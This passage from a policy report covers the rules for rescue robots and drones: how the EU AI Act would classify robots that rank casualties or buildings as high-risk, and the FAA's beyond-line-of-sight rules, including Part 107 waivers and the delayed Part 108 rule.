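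A robot's role affects its legal status as well as its risk. A robot that only maps a building probably isn't a triage system, while one that ranks casualties for medics probably is. A robot that sets the order in which crews search buildings is harder to classify. Keeping a person in charge may not be enough to avoid the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) treats a background-checking tool for recruitment as high-risk even though a person formally reviews the results, because in practice the tool heavily influences who advances. The same reasoning could apply to a robot's ranking of which buildings get help first.

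The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also lets civil protection authorities start using a high-risk system without prior authorization if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They have to request authorization during the use or soon afterwards, and they have to stop if the regulator refuses.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight in the United States

The main legal obstacle to deploying drones in the United States is the restriction on flying beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Operators need an individual waiver to do so under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for most commercial drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* argues that this significantly limits their use in disasters, when the area that needs help may stretch for dozens of miles. Emergency services can ask the FAA for faster approval, but they still need permission for each operation.

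In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. It missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final version (DroneXL, 2026). On 10 July, the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December, four days before another deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

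Until the rule takes effect, the FAA approves flights case by case. In November it allowed one company's drone to fly from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, inspecting a pipeline route and simulating a delivery on the way, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). That approval covers a route known in advance, but a rescue service often can't describe its route until the disaster has happened.

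The most disputed question in Part 108 is which aircraft must give way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. This matters for search and rescue because helicopters also fly low over disaster areas, often with casualties on board. Even if the final rule makes long flights routine, a rescue service will still need its own procedures for keeping drones and helicopters apart and for what a drone does if it loses contact near a helicopter.
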